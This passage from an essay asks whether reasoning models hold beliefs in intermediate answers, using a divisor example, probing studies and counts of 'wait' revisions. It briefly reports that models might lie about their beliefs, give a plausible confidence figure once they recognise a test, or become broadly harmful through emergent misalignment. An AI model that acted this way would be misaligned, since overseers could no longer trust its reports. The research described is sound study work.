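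An opponent can avoid the regress by saying that obvious steps need no further insight, and that only the results of harder steps count as new evidence. Staffel points out that hard problems don't always need an intermediate result. Fletcher may only have to think of the right two facts at the same time, after which the answer is obvious. This seems right about Fletcher, but the objection has more force for a language model. Once the trace contains "3 × 2 × 1 = 6", the model reads that line as input, the same way it reads the question. Still, the model produced the line, and the line contains no information about 360 that the model didn't already have, so it makes sense to treat the model's information as unchanged when deciding whether an answer was settled.

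### Hypotheses

A detective may also pick out one suspect and set about showing that he did it. The philosopher Michele Palmira (2020) calls this attitude "hypothesis" in *Inquiry and the doxastic attitudes*. An inquirer starts out neutral between the possible answers, and may then lean towards one before closing the inquiry. While she leans towards it, she concentrates on finding out whether it is correct. In Palmira's example, Lucy has several rival explanations and gives one of them priority. She wouldn't normally assert it outright, but she might say "I conjecture" that it is true. In *Rational Hypothesis*, he proposes that such an attitude is rational when, roughly, forming it is the best feasible way to make progress towards settling the question.

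Ana had a hypothesis when she tried her rule about exponents on 12, and she could have had transitional credences at the same time. Staffel explains that a person holds transitional attitudes towards every answer she considers possible, and that these attitudes shift as she reasons. A hypothesis concerns one answer and is steadier.

Palmira rejects the view that a hypothesis is just a fairly high credence, whether exact or imprecise, and Ana's case suggests why. Her credence in the rule might fall from 50% to 40% while she went on testing it, and her hypothesis would stay the same. Two people could also each have a credence of 40% that the answer is 6 but be conducting different inquiries, because one is trying to confirm that answer and the other is listing divisors to see how many there are.

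The distinction also affects what Claire should do about the lunch bill. *The Rational Inquirer* (2025), a book on disagreement, argues that after a disagreement people must double-check their conclusions but may keep them as hypotheses in the meantime. On that view, Claire may keep favouring $25 while she checks it, whereas on Staffel's view she might have to give $27 the same credence. Similarly, a model that kept 6 as a hypothesis after writing "wait" would probably test it, while one that only lowered its confidence might start over.

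Will Fleisher uses "endorsement" for a stronger commitment, that of a scientist who defends a theory, builds on it and plans her work around it before the evidence is conclusive. Endorsement would explain why a scientist who drops a hypothesis after many years seems to have changed her mind. A model is unlikely to have endorsed an intermediate answer that it abandons a few lines later.

### Acceptance for a purpose

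In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen describes belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. Unlike belief, acceptance is voluntary. A defence lawyer can argue from the premise that her client is innocent even if she privately thinks he is guilty.

Michael Bratman argues in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992) that what a person accepts can depend on the context. Someone planning a building project may assume the cost will be at the top of the estimated range, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. She doesn't believe it will cost that much, and she would give a lower figure if a friend asked for a prediction. Assent in Dennett's sense doesn't depend on such practical consequences.

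The lawyer and the builder show that a person can use a claim as a premise without believing it. Each stops using her premise when the purpose no longer applies, whereas a person keeps a belief from one context to another. Staffel also distinguishes acceptance from transitional attitudes, because people don't choose their credences, which respond to evidence, and holding a credence doesn't mean treating anything as true.

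The reverse combination may also be possible. Flamini (2024) argues that one thing we call suspending judgment is a mental act compatible with belief, and connects it with acceptance. If he is right, Ana could believe that the answer is 6 and still refrain from relying on it until she had checked, so her checking would not show that she lacked the belief.

A model might accept 6 as a working value, without believing it is correct, to see how the rest of a problem works out. Reliance on 6 in later steps is therefore better evidence of belief if the model also relies on 6 in tasks unrelated to its original purpose for adopting the number.

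### Supposition

To suppose something is to treat it as true temporarily to see what follows. Ana could suppose that 360 has exactly six divisors, find a seventh, and reject the supposition without ever having thought that the answer was 6. Staffel also expects supposition to differ from transitional attitudes, but she leaves the comparison to her readers.

A reasoner can suppose something before having any conditional credence about what follows from it. Ana can suppose that there are six divisors with no idea what would follow, and she may do it to find out. An objector might say that supposing p and finding q likely is just having a high credence in q given p, so we need no separate attitude to p. But that credence is the result of supposing p. If a trace omits the word "suppose", a reader could easily mistake the six for an answer the model favours.

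### What each reading predicts about the 6

These readings make different predictions, but no single measurement separates all of them. If a researcher interrupts the reasoning, a reasoner who believes the answer is 6 will say 6, and so will one who only thinks 6 is the most likely answer. A model with no attitude might also produce 6, because it is the most recent number in the text. High confidence doesn't separate a belief from a transitional credence either, as Fletcher's 90% shows. The best evidence for a belief would be a model that gives the answer high confidence, doesn't check it, and uses it in unrelated tasks. Weak belief has no row in the table because it is compatible with several of the attitudes listed there.

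The pattern in the last row stays the same whether or not 6 is correct. The more a model's checking and later use of an answer depend on signs of error, the less reason there is to call the answer only a pattern.

| What the 6 expresses | Confidence in 6 at the time of writing | Whether checking follows | Whether the reasoner uses 6 elsewhere | What happens on interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
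| A belief that settles the question | High | Only after new information or a reason for doubt | Yes, wherever it is relevant | The reasoner gives 6 without qualification |
| A transitional credence | Any level, though probably higher than for other answers | Yes, because the reasoning is unfinished | Rarely outside this problem | The reasoner gives the likeliest answer so far, often with a qualification, or declines to answer |
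| A hypothesis | Often moderate, and higher than for rival answers | Yes, and the checks are aimed at 6 | Mainly to plan further checks | The reasoner offers 6 as a conjecture |
| Acceptance for a purpose | Any level, even very low | Not necessarily | Yes, but only for that purpose | The reasoner gives 6 if the purpose calls for it, and otherwise the answer she thinks likeliest |
| A supposition | Any level, even zero | The reasoner works out what would follow from 6 | Only while the supposition lasts | The reasoner does not offer 6 unless she has other grounds for it |
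| No attitude, only a text pattern | No reliable link between writing 6 and favouring it | Where similar training texts contain a check, whether or not 6 is doubtful | Later text may copy 6, but other tasks show no consistent reliance on it | The model may repeat 6 because it is in the text, or give another answer |

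## Whether a model can hold a belief partway through a trace

The 6 in the divisor trace can express a belief only if the model can have beliefs, including ones that begin and end within a single trace. Philosophers who write about belief in language models mostly discuss lasting beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is in France. The belief expressed by the 6 would last only a few lines, from when the model worked out the number until it found the mistake.

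### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

We often infer what people believe from their behaviour, for instance by offering them bets. A language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money, but researchers can read and alter everything inside it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for beliefs in a model's hidden states, in the form of an internal marker that tags claims as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to write. They propose four criteria that such a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

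Accuracy means that the marker is mostly right about claims whose truth the model ought to know. Otherwise, beliefs couldn't help explain why the model does well. The criterion applies to the marker's record over many claims, so a wrong answer can still be a belief. A marker that is right about most simple arithmetic and wrong about 360 can still pass. But accuracy alone is weak evidence of belief, since other properties often coincide with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had scored over 80% on statements about common facts, none of which contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

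A coherent marker gives consistent verdicts. If the model marks "360 has six divisors" as true after writing the 6, it should mark "360 has 24 divisors" as false and "360 has fewer than ten divisors" as true. Rewording the claim shouldn't change the verdict, and the marker should work for combinations such as "360 has six divisors and Paris is in France".

Uniformity requires the same marker to work across subjects, so a marker found using sentences about cities should also work for sentences about divisors. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that models fail this criterion. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the hidden-state direction that indicates truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. The criterion is partly practical, though. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject might still have beliefs, but researchers would have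 trouble finding them.

Use is the requirement that the marker guide what the model does, as a belief would. Researchers can test this by altering the marker and checking how the model's behaviour changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends an umbrella for going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper, it was relying on that representation. Similarly, pushing "360 has six divisors" towards falsity just after the model writes 6 should make it less likely to build on that answer.

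### Representing six as the answer, or predicting "6"

Just before a model writes "6", its last hidden state normally gives that token a fairly high probability. But a state that predicts "6" need not represent 360 as having six divisors. For example, if a story contains the words "The careless pupil wrote that the number of divisors of 360 was", a model might predict "6" next even if it represents the correct number as 24.

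Accuracy doesn't separate the two kinds of state if the true answers to the test sentences are also the most likely text. Uniformity doesn't either, because models predict text in every subject. Coherence is more useful, since a bare prediction of "6" implies nothing about whether 360 has fewer than ten divisors. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that properties other than truth also give coherent verdicts, such as being believed by most Westerners. The careless pupil's opinions might be coherent too.

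Researchers can distinguish a belief from a token prediction by testing how the model uses it. Token predictions determine what the model writes, but a belief about the number of divisors should also affect other answers that depend on that number, even where nobody would write "6". Researchers could alter the state and then ask the model whether a random whole number from 1 to 360 is more likely to divide 360 or to be a multiple of 50. There are seven such multiples, so the answer depends on whether 360 has six divisors or 24. If the alteration changes only how often the model writes "6", the state was a prediction. If it also changes the answer about multiples of 50 in the right direction, the state probably represented a claim about 360.

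### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add the condition that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. In their view, this distinguishes belief from imagining and other ways of representing the world. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one, but if she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it's false.

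Hofweber and colleagues argue that models with only ordinary pre-training generally have no beliefs. Pre-training adjusts a model until its probabilities match the text in its training data, so its internal states are correct if they help with that. A false picture of the world would count as correct if it predicted the text better. But truth can become a standard for these states if people reward the model for truthful answers, if a camera connects it to the world, or if developers deliberately choose true text for its training. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models trained or connected to the world in these ways may well have beliefs.

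Herrmann and Levinstein think a system's training objective doesn't settle how the system meets it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and tracking the truth helped. A model might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this and still deny that truth is the standard for the model's states, since a falsehood that helped it predict text would serve the same purpose.

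Their argument has the awkward consequence that a reasoning model's intermediate answers might not be beliefs. R1-Zero's reward depended on a correct final answer but not on the content of its trace. This ties the final answer to truth more closely than ratings do, because raters can only reward what they believe to be true. But truth might then be the standard for the 24 and not for the 6, which only had to help the model reach a correct final answer. A wrong 6 could do that by leading to a useful check.

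A defender of the belief reading can reply that training doesn't shape each line of a trace separately. If the model assesses intermediate and final answers with the same marker of truth, training has selected that marker because it helps get final answers right, and it may have the same function when the model applies it to the 6. This reply seems plausible, but it depends on whether models use the same marker for both.

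Hofweber and colleagues also define a credence for language models. They consider the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways the model might agree, as(p), and all the ways it might disagree, ds(p), and leave out other responses:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose that after writing 6, the model would agree that 360 has six divisors with probability 0.63, disagree with probability 0.07, and say something else the rest of the time. Its credence is then 0.63/0.70, or 0.9. If the same method gave a credence of 0.5 that 360 has 24 divisors, the two credences would be incoherent, because they add up to 1.4 and the claims can't both be true. Using this method during a trace is a form of forced answering, since it interrupts the model. Hofweber and colleagues add that the method measures only the belief a model reveals, and fails for a model that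 can lie.

They don't think that norms for revising beliefs apply to present models. The standard Bayesian norm is that someone who learns E should move from her old credences P₀ to

$$P_1(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid E)$$

and it is unclear what counts as evidence for a language model. Mathematics adds a further difficulty. If the model notices that 8 divides 360, it has found a necessary truth, to which an ideally coherent reasoner would already have given a credence of 1. Conditioning on it would change nothing, and such a reasoner would never have written 6 in the first place. So this norm can't tell us whether the step from 6 to 24 was a reasonable revision. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should hang together over time, though they suggest that it may be reasonable to expect some stability within one run.

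### Dispositions that last for a few hundred tokens

On a dispositional view, having a belief means being inclined to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates narrow versions of this view, which leave out conscious experience, from wide versions, which include it. It quotes a narrow version by Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Ana had this disposition when she used 6 to work out a probability in her next exercise.

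In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broad view of belief, on which believing something means fitting a profile of typical actions, thoughts and feelings. Someone who believes that 360 has six divisors would be surprised to find a seventh. A believer can fit the profile partly, and if models have no experiences, they can fit at most part of it. *AI Wellbeing* argues that nearly all the theories it considers allow language agents to have beliefs. But language agents add things like stored memories and plans to a language model, and a model writing a single trace may have neither.

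A disposition doesn't have to last long. Someone who hears a knock may believe that it's the postman until she opens the door. In those few seconds she might look for a pen to sign with, and she would be surprised to see her neighbour. So a few hundred tokens isn't, in principle, too short a time for a model to hold a belief. The number of different things the reasoner would do because of the disposition matters more than how long it lasts.

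The breadth of a disposition is easier to test in a model than in a person. Researchers can copy a run just after the model writes "6 divisors" and give each copy a different question that depends on the number. If the copies consistently answer as though 360 had six divisors, the disposition was broad, even if the model would have written "wait" on the next line of the original run. Researchers would also need a comparison in which the text attributes the 6 to somebody else, because a model may reuse a number just because it is in the context.

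Schwitzgebel also distinguishes a belief from a judgment, the event of sincerely taking something to be true. The 6 might express a judgment even if the model never acquires the broad dispositions of a believer, and replacing that judgment would still be a change of mind. However, if the first judgment wouldn't affect anything else the model does, it will be hard to distinguish from a line of text.

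A related approach, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to attribute beliefs wherever doing so helps predict behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts it, but warns that models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether such attributions predict what models decide, and finds them a useful abstraction. But it covers only single decisions, and it accepts that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that models have beliefs. On this approach, the 6 would count as a belief only if treating it as one helped predict what comes next in the trace. If a model checks nearly every first answer, doubtful or not, saying that it believes 6 doesn't help predict whether it will check.

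### Role-play

The "I" in "wait, I made a mistake" might refer to a character. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argued that we understand chatbots better by treating what they write as role-play than by crediting them with human-like mental states. On this view, the model produces the words of a careful problem-solver, and the belief that 360 has six divisors belongs to that character, as a detective's suspicions belong to the detective and not the novelist. Marks and colleagues (2026) develop a related idea, that a model learns in pre-training to write as many different authors would, and so continually selects the persona that best suits its context. In a long mathematical trace, a suitable persona is someone who checks their work.

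If the belief belongs only to a character, a visible revision is like a detective in a novel changing his mind on page 200, which can happen even though the novelist chose the culprit before starting. On the role-play view, it would therefore be easy to say that the character had changed its mind, but we still wouldn't know whether the model had already settled on 24.

The comparison with fiction doesn't hold for calculation. A novelist can write that a character solved a hard equation without solving it herself, but a model whose character reaches 24 by valid steps has to produce those steps, and some process in the model has to get them right. An actor improvising a correct proof also has to do the mathematics, so being in character doesn't rule out a belief. David Chalmers (2025) considers the similar possibility that a model can realise a role, not just play it.

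Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to measure the difference between saying something and believing it. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras, and used truth probes to score false claims that the characters would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. On a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, fine-tuning the model on answers given in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05.

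Behavioural tests gave similar results. The researchers presented a claim as the model's own earlier answer, then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model fine-tuned on in-character answers defended 14% of its claims and reasoned from them in 35% of follow-up questions. The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful. This raised the scores of false claims about historical evils by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the claims tested and reasoned from 82% of them. The two tests used different claims, so the comparison is rough.

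Role-play had some effect on the probes. Among false claims on the same topics, those the character would have believed kept relatively higher scores. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that the probes might track something other than belief, such as how likely a sentence is to appear. Still, their results suggest that a model can show every outward sign of being sincerely "in character" while still representing the character's claims as false. Applied to a trace, the same tests would check whether the model represents the 6 as true, defends it when challenged and reasons from it elsewhere.

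### Weights, run or character

If the 6 expresses a belief, something has to have that belief. One candidate is the model's weights, the parameters set by training. They may well hold lasting beliefs, since a model will name the capital of France in many separate conversations. But the weights are the same before and after "wait". They dispose the model to favour 6 after one text and 24 after a longer one, and both dispositions exist throughout the trace. If beliefs belong to the weights alone, no belief changes during a trace.

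Earlier research on belief revision in language models changed the models' weights. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* describes models whose initial judgments combine the views of many authors, and so may be inconsistent even if each author is consistent. The researchers had models write down their judgments and what follows from them, then trained the models on that text, which substantially reduced the inconsistencies. Hofweber and colleagues discuss belief change through fine-tuning and direct editing, which also alter the weights from outside, whereas replacing a 6 with a 24 in a trace leaves the weights unchanged.

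A better candidate for the believer is one run of the model, meaning the weights, the text so far and the hidden states computed over it. A run can favour 6 at one point and 24 later, as a revision requires. It is an odd believer because researchers can copy it. If they do so just after the 6, one copy may write "wait" and the other may stop. The run could still have had a belief before the copying, since both copies would start with that belief and only one would give it up.

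The character is harder to count, because a trace might contain an "I" who proposes 6 and a "we" who rejects it, and it can be unclear whether these are one character or two. The character also can't do anything that the run doesn't do. We can describe what the character believes by reading the trace as a story, but we have to study the run to find out whether anything relied on the 6. The run is therefore the most useful bearer of a belief in an intermediate answer, even if a character states the answer.

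### What carries a commitment from one token to the next

For the run to be committed to the 6, something must carry the commitment forward to later tokens, and the written text is part of what does this. Suppose the model is nearly undecided and gives "6" a probability of 0.55 and "24" a probability of 0.45. The software picks "6", though nothing in the earlier hidden states determined that it would. The model then has to continue a text that contains a 6, so writing the number down may help create a commitment instead of reporting an existing one.

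A model may not keep to a choice it hasn't written down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a guessing game in which a model has to keep a choice in mind while it answers questions. In one example, the model's choice shifts from an Arctic bear to a panda. All its answers are true of both animals, so a reader wouldn't notice the change. Earlier hidden states could in principle have preserved the choice of the bear, but the model didn't keep to it. A written answer gives the model something more definite to keep to.

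However, the commitment, if there is one, depends on the model's hidden states as well as the text. The model can use the 6 in later tokens only through the hidden states it computes over it, which may also represent how the 6 came about and whether the model treats it as true. The model could therefore be committed to the 6 in a trace that concludes "so 6 divisors" but not when the same digit appears in a story about a careless pupil. A human reader can't tell from the digit alone whether the hidden states represent a commitment.

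### Attempts to measure beliefs during a trace

In 2025, several researchers tried to follow a model's beliefs through its reasoning and posted their results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI safety. In *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sosis gave simple mathematics questions with three options to five Qwen1.5 models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and had not been trained to reason at length. No model got more than half of the questions right without a chain of thought, but all except the smallest got over 75% right with one.

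Sosis restarted the reasoning ten times from the end of each sentence to see what answers the new versions reached. Sosis also forced the model to answer by prompting it with "The answer is", and trained probes to predict the final answer.

On questions that a model originally got right, nearly all the restarted versions also ended in the right answer, except with the smallest model. But when forced to answer 60% to 80% of the way through, the models did barely better than at the start. The probes were close to chance for most of the reasoning, and became confident only when the model calculated the answer. The reasoning therefore led fairly predictably to the right answer, but Sosis found little sign that the models had that answer before they calculated it.

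*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes a similar search in a larger model, Gemma-3 27B, with 500 two-option questions from a harder test. The probes had to identify the correct answer from hidden states in the last 100 tokens of reasoning traces that averaged about 260 tokens. Their accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's own only in the last ten. The post concludes that the model mainly uses its reasoning as a scratchpad and computes the answer late.

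These null results concern the final answer, so they don't show that models lack beliefs in their intermediate answers. In the divisor trace, a probe trained to predict 24 would not be testing for the model's earlier belief in 6. To address this, Sosis trained other probes to predict what the model would answer if interrupted. These seemed to work at first, but they had largely learned which answer letters the models favoured at particular points in the reasoning.

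In the Gemma experiment, the probes could read the answer earlier when the prompt told the model to choose an answer first and then work out its confidence. This is more encouraging for the belief reading because it suggests that an answer the model has already chosen may be readable from its hidden states, though the probes may only have detected that the model had written the answer down. According to the post, a belief could also be spread over many tokens, and a probe that reads one token at a time would miss it.

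In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach with logical problems. They cut the reasoning short and asked the model how confident it was in the final answer, hoping to find out which steps influenced that answer. The Gemma post objects that a model might recognise such a question as a test and report a plausible figure instead of its real confidence.

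Some forum experiments had negative results, but *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports that probes could predict the final answer before the reasoning began on all but one dataset. The questions may have been easy enough for the model to answer without reasoning. The forum results therefore don't support a general claim that models lack a readable view of the answer during a trace. They also come from models that seldom revise the way R1 does.

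### Whether beliefs stay consistent as the text grows

A belief might also change during a trace for no reason stated in the text. Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that models' beliefs can shift over long sessions of talking or reading. If something similar happens in long traces, a fall in confidence in the 6 might be drift unrelated to any error.

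Drift is hard to measure with ordinary questions, because a model that changes its answer may just be bad at the task. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. An invented example is a question that asks for a divisor of 360 and offers 5, 8, 9 and 12. Researchers can then compare the model's beliefs before and after the text grows without also measuring its ability to find the right answer.

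Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further pre-training on code and mathematics did, but models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and consistent-looking text don't necessarily go together. A trace that reads as an orderly series of corrections may therefore be a poor guide to whether the model's beliefs changed in that order. To show that a belief in the 6 ended at "wait", researchers would have to compare the change there with the changes in stretches of similar length that contain no revision.

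## How often models replace their first answer, and what revision phrases signal

In the divisor example, the model writes 6, then "wait", then 24. In real traces, models change their answers like this much less often than the number of "waits" might suggest. After writing an answer, a model usually goes over the problem again and writes the same answer. Researchers can establish this from the text alone by comparing each intermediate answer with the one before it.

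### Five kinds of transition

Kang and colleagues did this for eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 traces from each model. More than half of the traces came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a hard American school competition, because each model attempted those 60 problems 32 times. The rest came from the AMC (another competition), a set of Olympiad problems, and MATH-500, which is easier.

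The language model that picked out the candidate answers could complete a trivial last step, such as adding two numbers when the problem asked for their sum. Software then marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Comparing each answer with the next gives five types of transition, shown here for the divisor problem:

- correct to correct (24, then 24 again)
- incorrect to the same incorrect answer (6, then 6 again)
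- incorrect to correct (6, then 24)
- incorrect to a different incorrect answer (6, then 12)
- correct to incorrect (24, then 6)

Kang and colleagues call a transition confirmatory when the answer stays the same and corrective when it changes from incorrect to correct. Over 90% of the transitions were confirmatory, and corrective ones usually made up less than 2%.

A model could correct every mistake it makes and still produce figures much like these. Suppose it writes ten traces with six answers each. In eight of them, the first answer is right and the model repeats it five times. In the other two, the first answer is wrong, but the second is right and the model repeats it four times. Of the 50 transitions, 48 are confirmatory and two are corrective. The method also counts a restatement as a confirmatory transition, such as when a trace concludes "so the answer is 24" and puts 24 in a box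 on the next line, even if the model checked nothing in between.

Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers gives a better idea of how much the models corrected. Averaged over the five problem sets, final answers were more accurate than first answers by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B gained the most, going from 81.2% to 84.7%. Since 18.8% of its first answers were wrong, the gain equals about a fifth of its mistakes. For the other seven models, the share was between 7% and 17%. The models may have corrected a somewhat larger share of their mistakes, because these gains are net of any correct answers they replaced with wrong ones. The gains were larger on the Olympiad problems, from 3.4 to 8.6 points.

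These models sometimes replace a wrong answer with the right one, but they seem to leave most wrong first answers uncorrected. Between about a sixth and almost half of all tokens came after the first answer, depending on the model.

### One answer, proposed many times

Cheng and colleagues counted the different answers in each trace as three models worked on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. In 84% to 89% of traces, depending on the model, every proposed answer was the same. The models proposed that answer an average of 4.7, 6.0 and 8.6 times. About 3% or 4% of traces contained three or more different answers, and these traces averaged 17 to 27 proposals.

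These counts probably overstate how persistent answers are, because they leave out answers introduced with "maybe" and traces in which the model ran out of space before reaching a final answer.

Cheng and colleagues then checked the word immediately after each proposal, counting seven words as signs of backtracking: "wait", "but", "however", "hmm", "alternatively", "maybe" and "another". One of these words followed 52% to 62% of the proposals that were not the last in their trace, though only about 40% on simple school word problems. After the last proposal, the figure was between 1% and 2%. This figure is low partly by definition, because if a model writes "wait" after proposing 24 and later proposes 24 again, the earlier proposal is no longer the last one.

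The two sets of counts imply that even if one of the seven words followed every mid-trace proposal in the traces with several answers, which is surely an exaggeration, about half of all these words would still fall in traces that never propose a second answer. A reader who sees "wait" after an answer can therefore infer that the reasoning will continue, but has little reason to expect a different answer.

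### Why repeating an answer is ambiguous

A model that writes the answer 24 six times may have believed it from the first time. If so, the later passages are habitual checking, and they change nothing because the model had already settled on its answer.

We would also expect a hypothesis to persist. When a first answer is correct, genuine checks will confirm it, and in Kang and colleagues' traces the first answer was correct between 62% and 89% of the time. Someone who wrote 24 with doubt and tested it five ways would leave the same record of six 24s as someone who never doubted it. An answer that survives its checks therefore doesn't show that the reasoner was committed to it before them.

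Or the repetition may be a writing habit with no attitude behind it. Models learned from long traces full of rechecking, and DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no extra reward for ending a trace early.

If models recheck answers out of doubt rather than habit, they should recheck more on harder problems. Kang and colleagues found that most of their models wrote more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones. Mistral's Magistral Small averaged 9.3 candidate answers on MATH-500 and 3.9 on the harder 2024 AIME. This favours habit over doubt, but not decisively, because rechecking a hard problem takes much longer. A model with limited space may have room for one thorough check of an AIME answer, but could restate an easy answer many times. The measure also compares whole sets of problems, so it can't show whether a model checks more when it has made a mistake in a particular trace.

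### "Aha" moments

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's sudden use of "wait" as an "aha moment", suggesting that the model had gained an insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) turned this idea into a testable definition. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with the same reinforcement learning method DeepSeek had used, and saved copies of each model (checkpoints) during training. The models worked on cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 problems, and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them.

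For a question q and checkpoint k, an "aha" moment has to meet conditions on all the earlier checkpoints i and on k itself:

$$P_i(\text{correct}\mid q) < \delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_i(\text{shift}\mid q) < \delta_2 \qquad \text{for every } i<k$$

$$P_k(\text{correct}\mid q,\ \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct}\mid q) > \delta_3$$

A "shift" is a point where the trace gives up one strategy for another, and the researchers choose the thresholds δ. A sample meets the definition if earlier versions of the model almost always failed on the question and seldom changed strategy, and the present version succeeds more often in traces where it changes strategy than it does overall. Across all three tasks, only 1.79% of samples met the definition.

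A change of mind doesn't have to meet this demanding standard for insight, since a model could change its mind on a question it had always been able to answer. The wider category of shifts is therefore more relevant here. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for shifts in over a million traces, counting only those that came with a cue such as "wait" or "actually". It found them in 6.31% of traces. This is far below the rate at which Cheng and colleagues found backtracking words, partly because most "waits" introduce another look at the same solution rather than a new strategy. The reported shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 itself are inconsistent, with between 0% and 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table.

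Traces with shifts were also less accurate overall, though for the smallest Qwen model this varied by task. On mathematics, 14.4% of its traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 32.7% of those without one. On crosswords, the traces with shifts did better, at 20.1% against 9.6%, but the difference was not statistically reliable once d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same clue. The pooled figures for all three tasks, 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without, are misleading because shifts were most common in the Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without them.

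D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction, but shifts could be both. Lower accuracy after a shift is compatible with the model shifting in response to trouble. Students who cross out a lot of working also tend to get lower marks, but the crossing out doesn't cause them. Models shift more on problems they find hard, and when the researchers compared traces on the same mathematics problem, the accuracy gap between traces with and without shifts fell from about 18 percentage points to about 8. Some of the remaining gap may also reflect trouble that came before the shift, because a trace that has already gone wrong gives the model more reason to try something else.

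Their measure of uncertainty gives this idea less support. For each trace, they averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If shifts were a response to uncertainty, they should be more common in high-entropy traces. They were in crosswords and Rush Hour, but in mathematics the odds of a shift were lower when entropy was higher. An average over a whole trace might miss a brief rise in uncertainty just before the shift, so the result is stronger evidence against a general link than against a local one.

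### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Models develop the ability to continue sensibly after a "wait" during pre-training, before any reinforcement learning or distillation, which makes it harder to dismiss revision phrases as a late addition to their style. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested 40 checkpoints of the open OLMo-2 models, saved at different points of pre-training.

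In one set of tests, another model inserted small errors into correct reasoning, which led to a wrong answer. The researchers gave the OLMo-2 checkpoint this reasoning, added "Wait," and let it continue. In the other set, they used the checkpoint's own failed attempts. For example, they asked a partly trained 32-billion-parameter model which input would make a short program return a certain text, and it repeated that text. After they added "Wait," it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and worked out a correct input.

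With planted errors, 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and test produced at least one recovery. With the models' own errors, 154 did. One recovery in a whole test is an easy threshold to meet, and the researchers counted a correct answer as reflection even if the model never mentioned the error. The steady rise in accuracy with more pre-training is more informative. On average, accuracy on these tests had a correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of the computing power used. With more pre-training, the models also acknowledged errors explicitly more often, and these acknowledgments contributed more to their recoveries.

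Pre-training text contains many examples of people correcting themselves, which may explain this. The figure for models' own errors may be lower because the self-correction tests used only questions that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong, so the models may have lacked the knowledge to do better. The researchers supplied the "Wait," in all of these tests, so the results show what the models could do after that word but not whether they would have written it in the right places.

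### Adding "wait" from outside

Earlier in 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues popularized the inserted "Wait" in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, with a method called budget forcing. When a model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the ending and adds "Wait", so the model has to continue. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* that making a model reason longer this way improves its accuracy if the model has first learned from long reasoning traces.

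In budget forcing, the software inserts the word "Wait", so the word can't be a sign of doubt or of anything else the model has noticed. If the model then finds an error, it does so after the word appears. Some of the "waits" that models write themselves may also be instructions to look again, written before the model has any reason to, much as a person might check every sum as a rule.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried adding a cue. They had their models answer each question, then queried them again with "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On crosswords it rose by less than half a point, and on Rush Hour it hardly moved. The gains were greater on questions where entropy had been high the first time.

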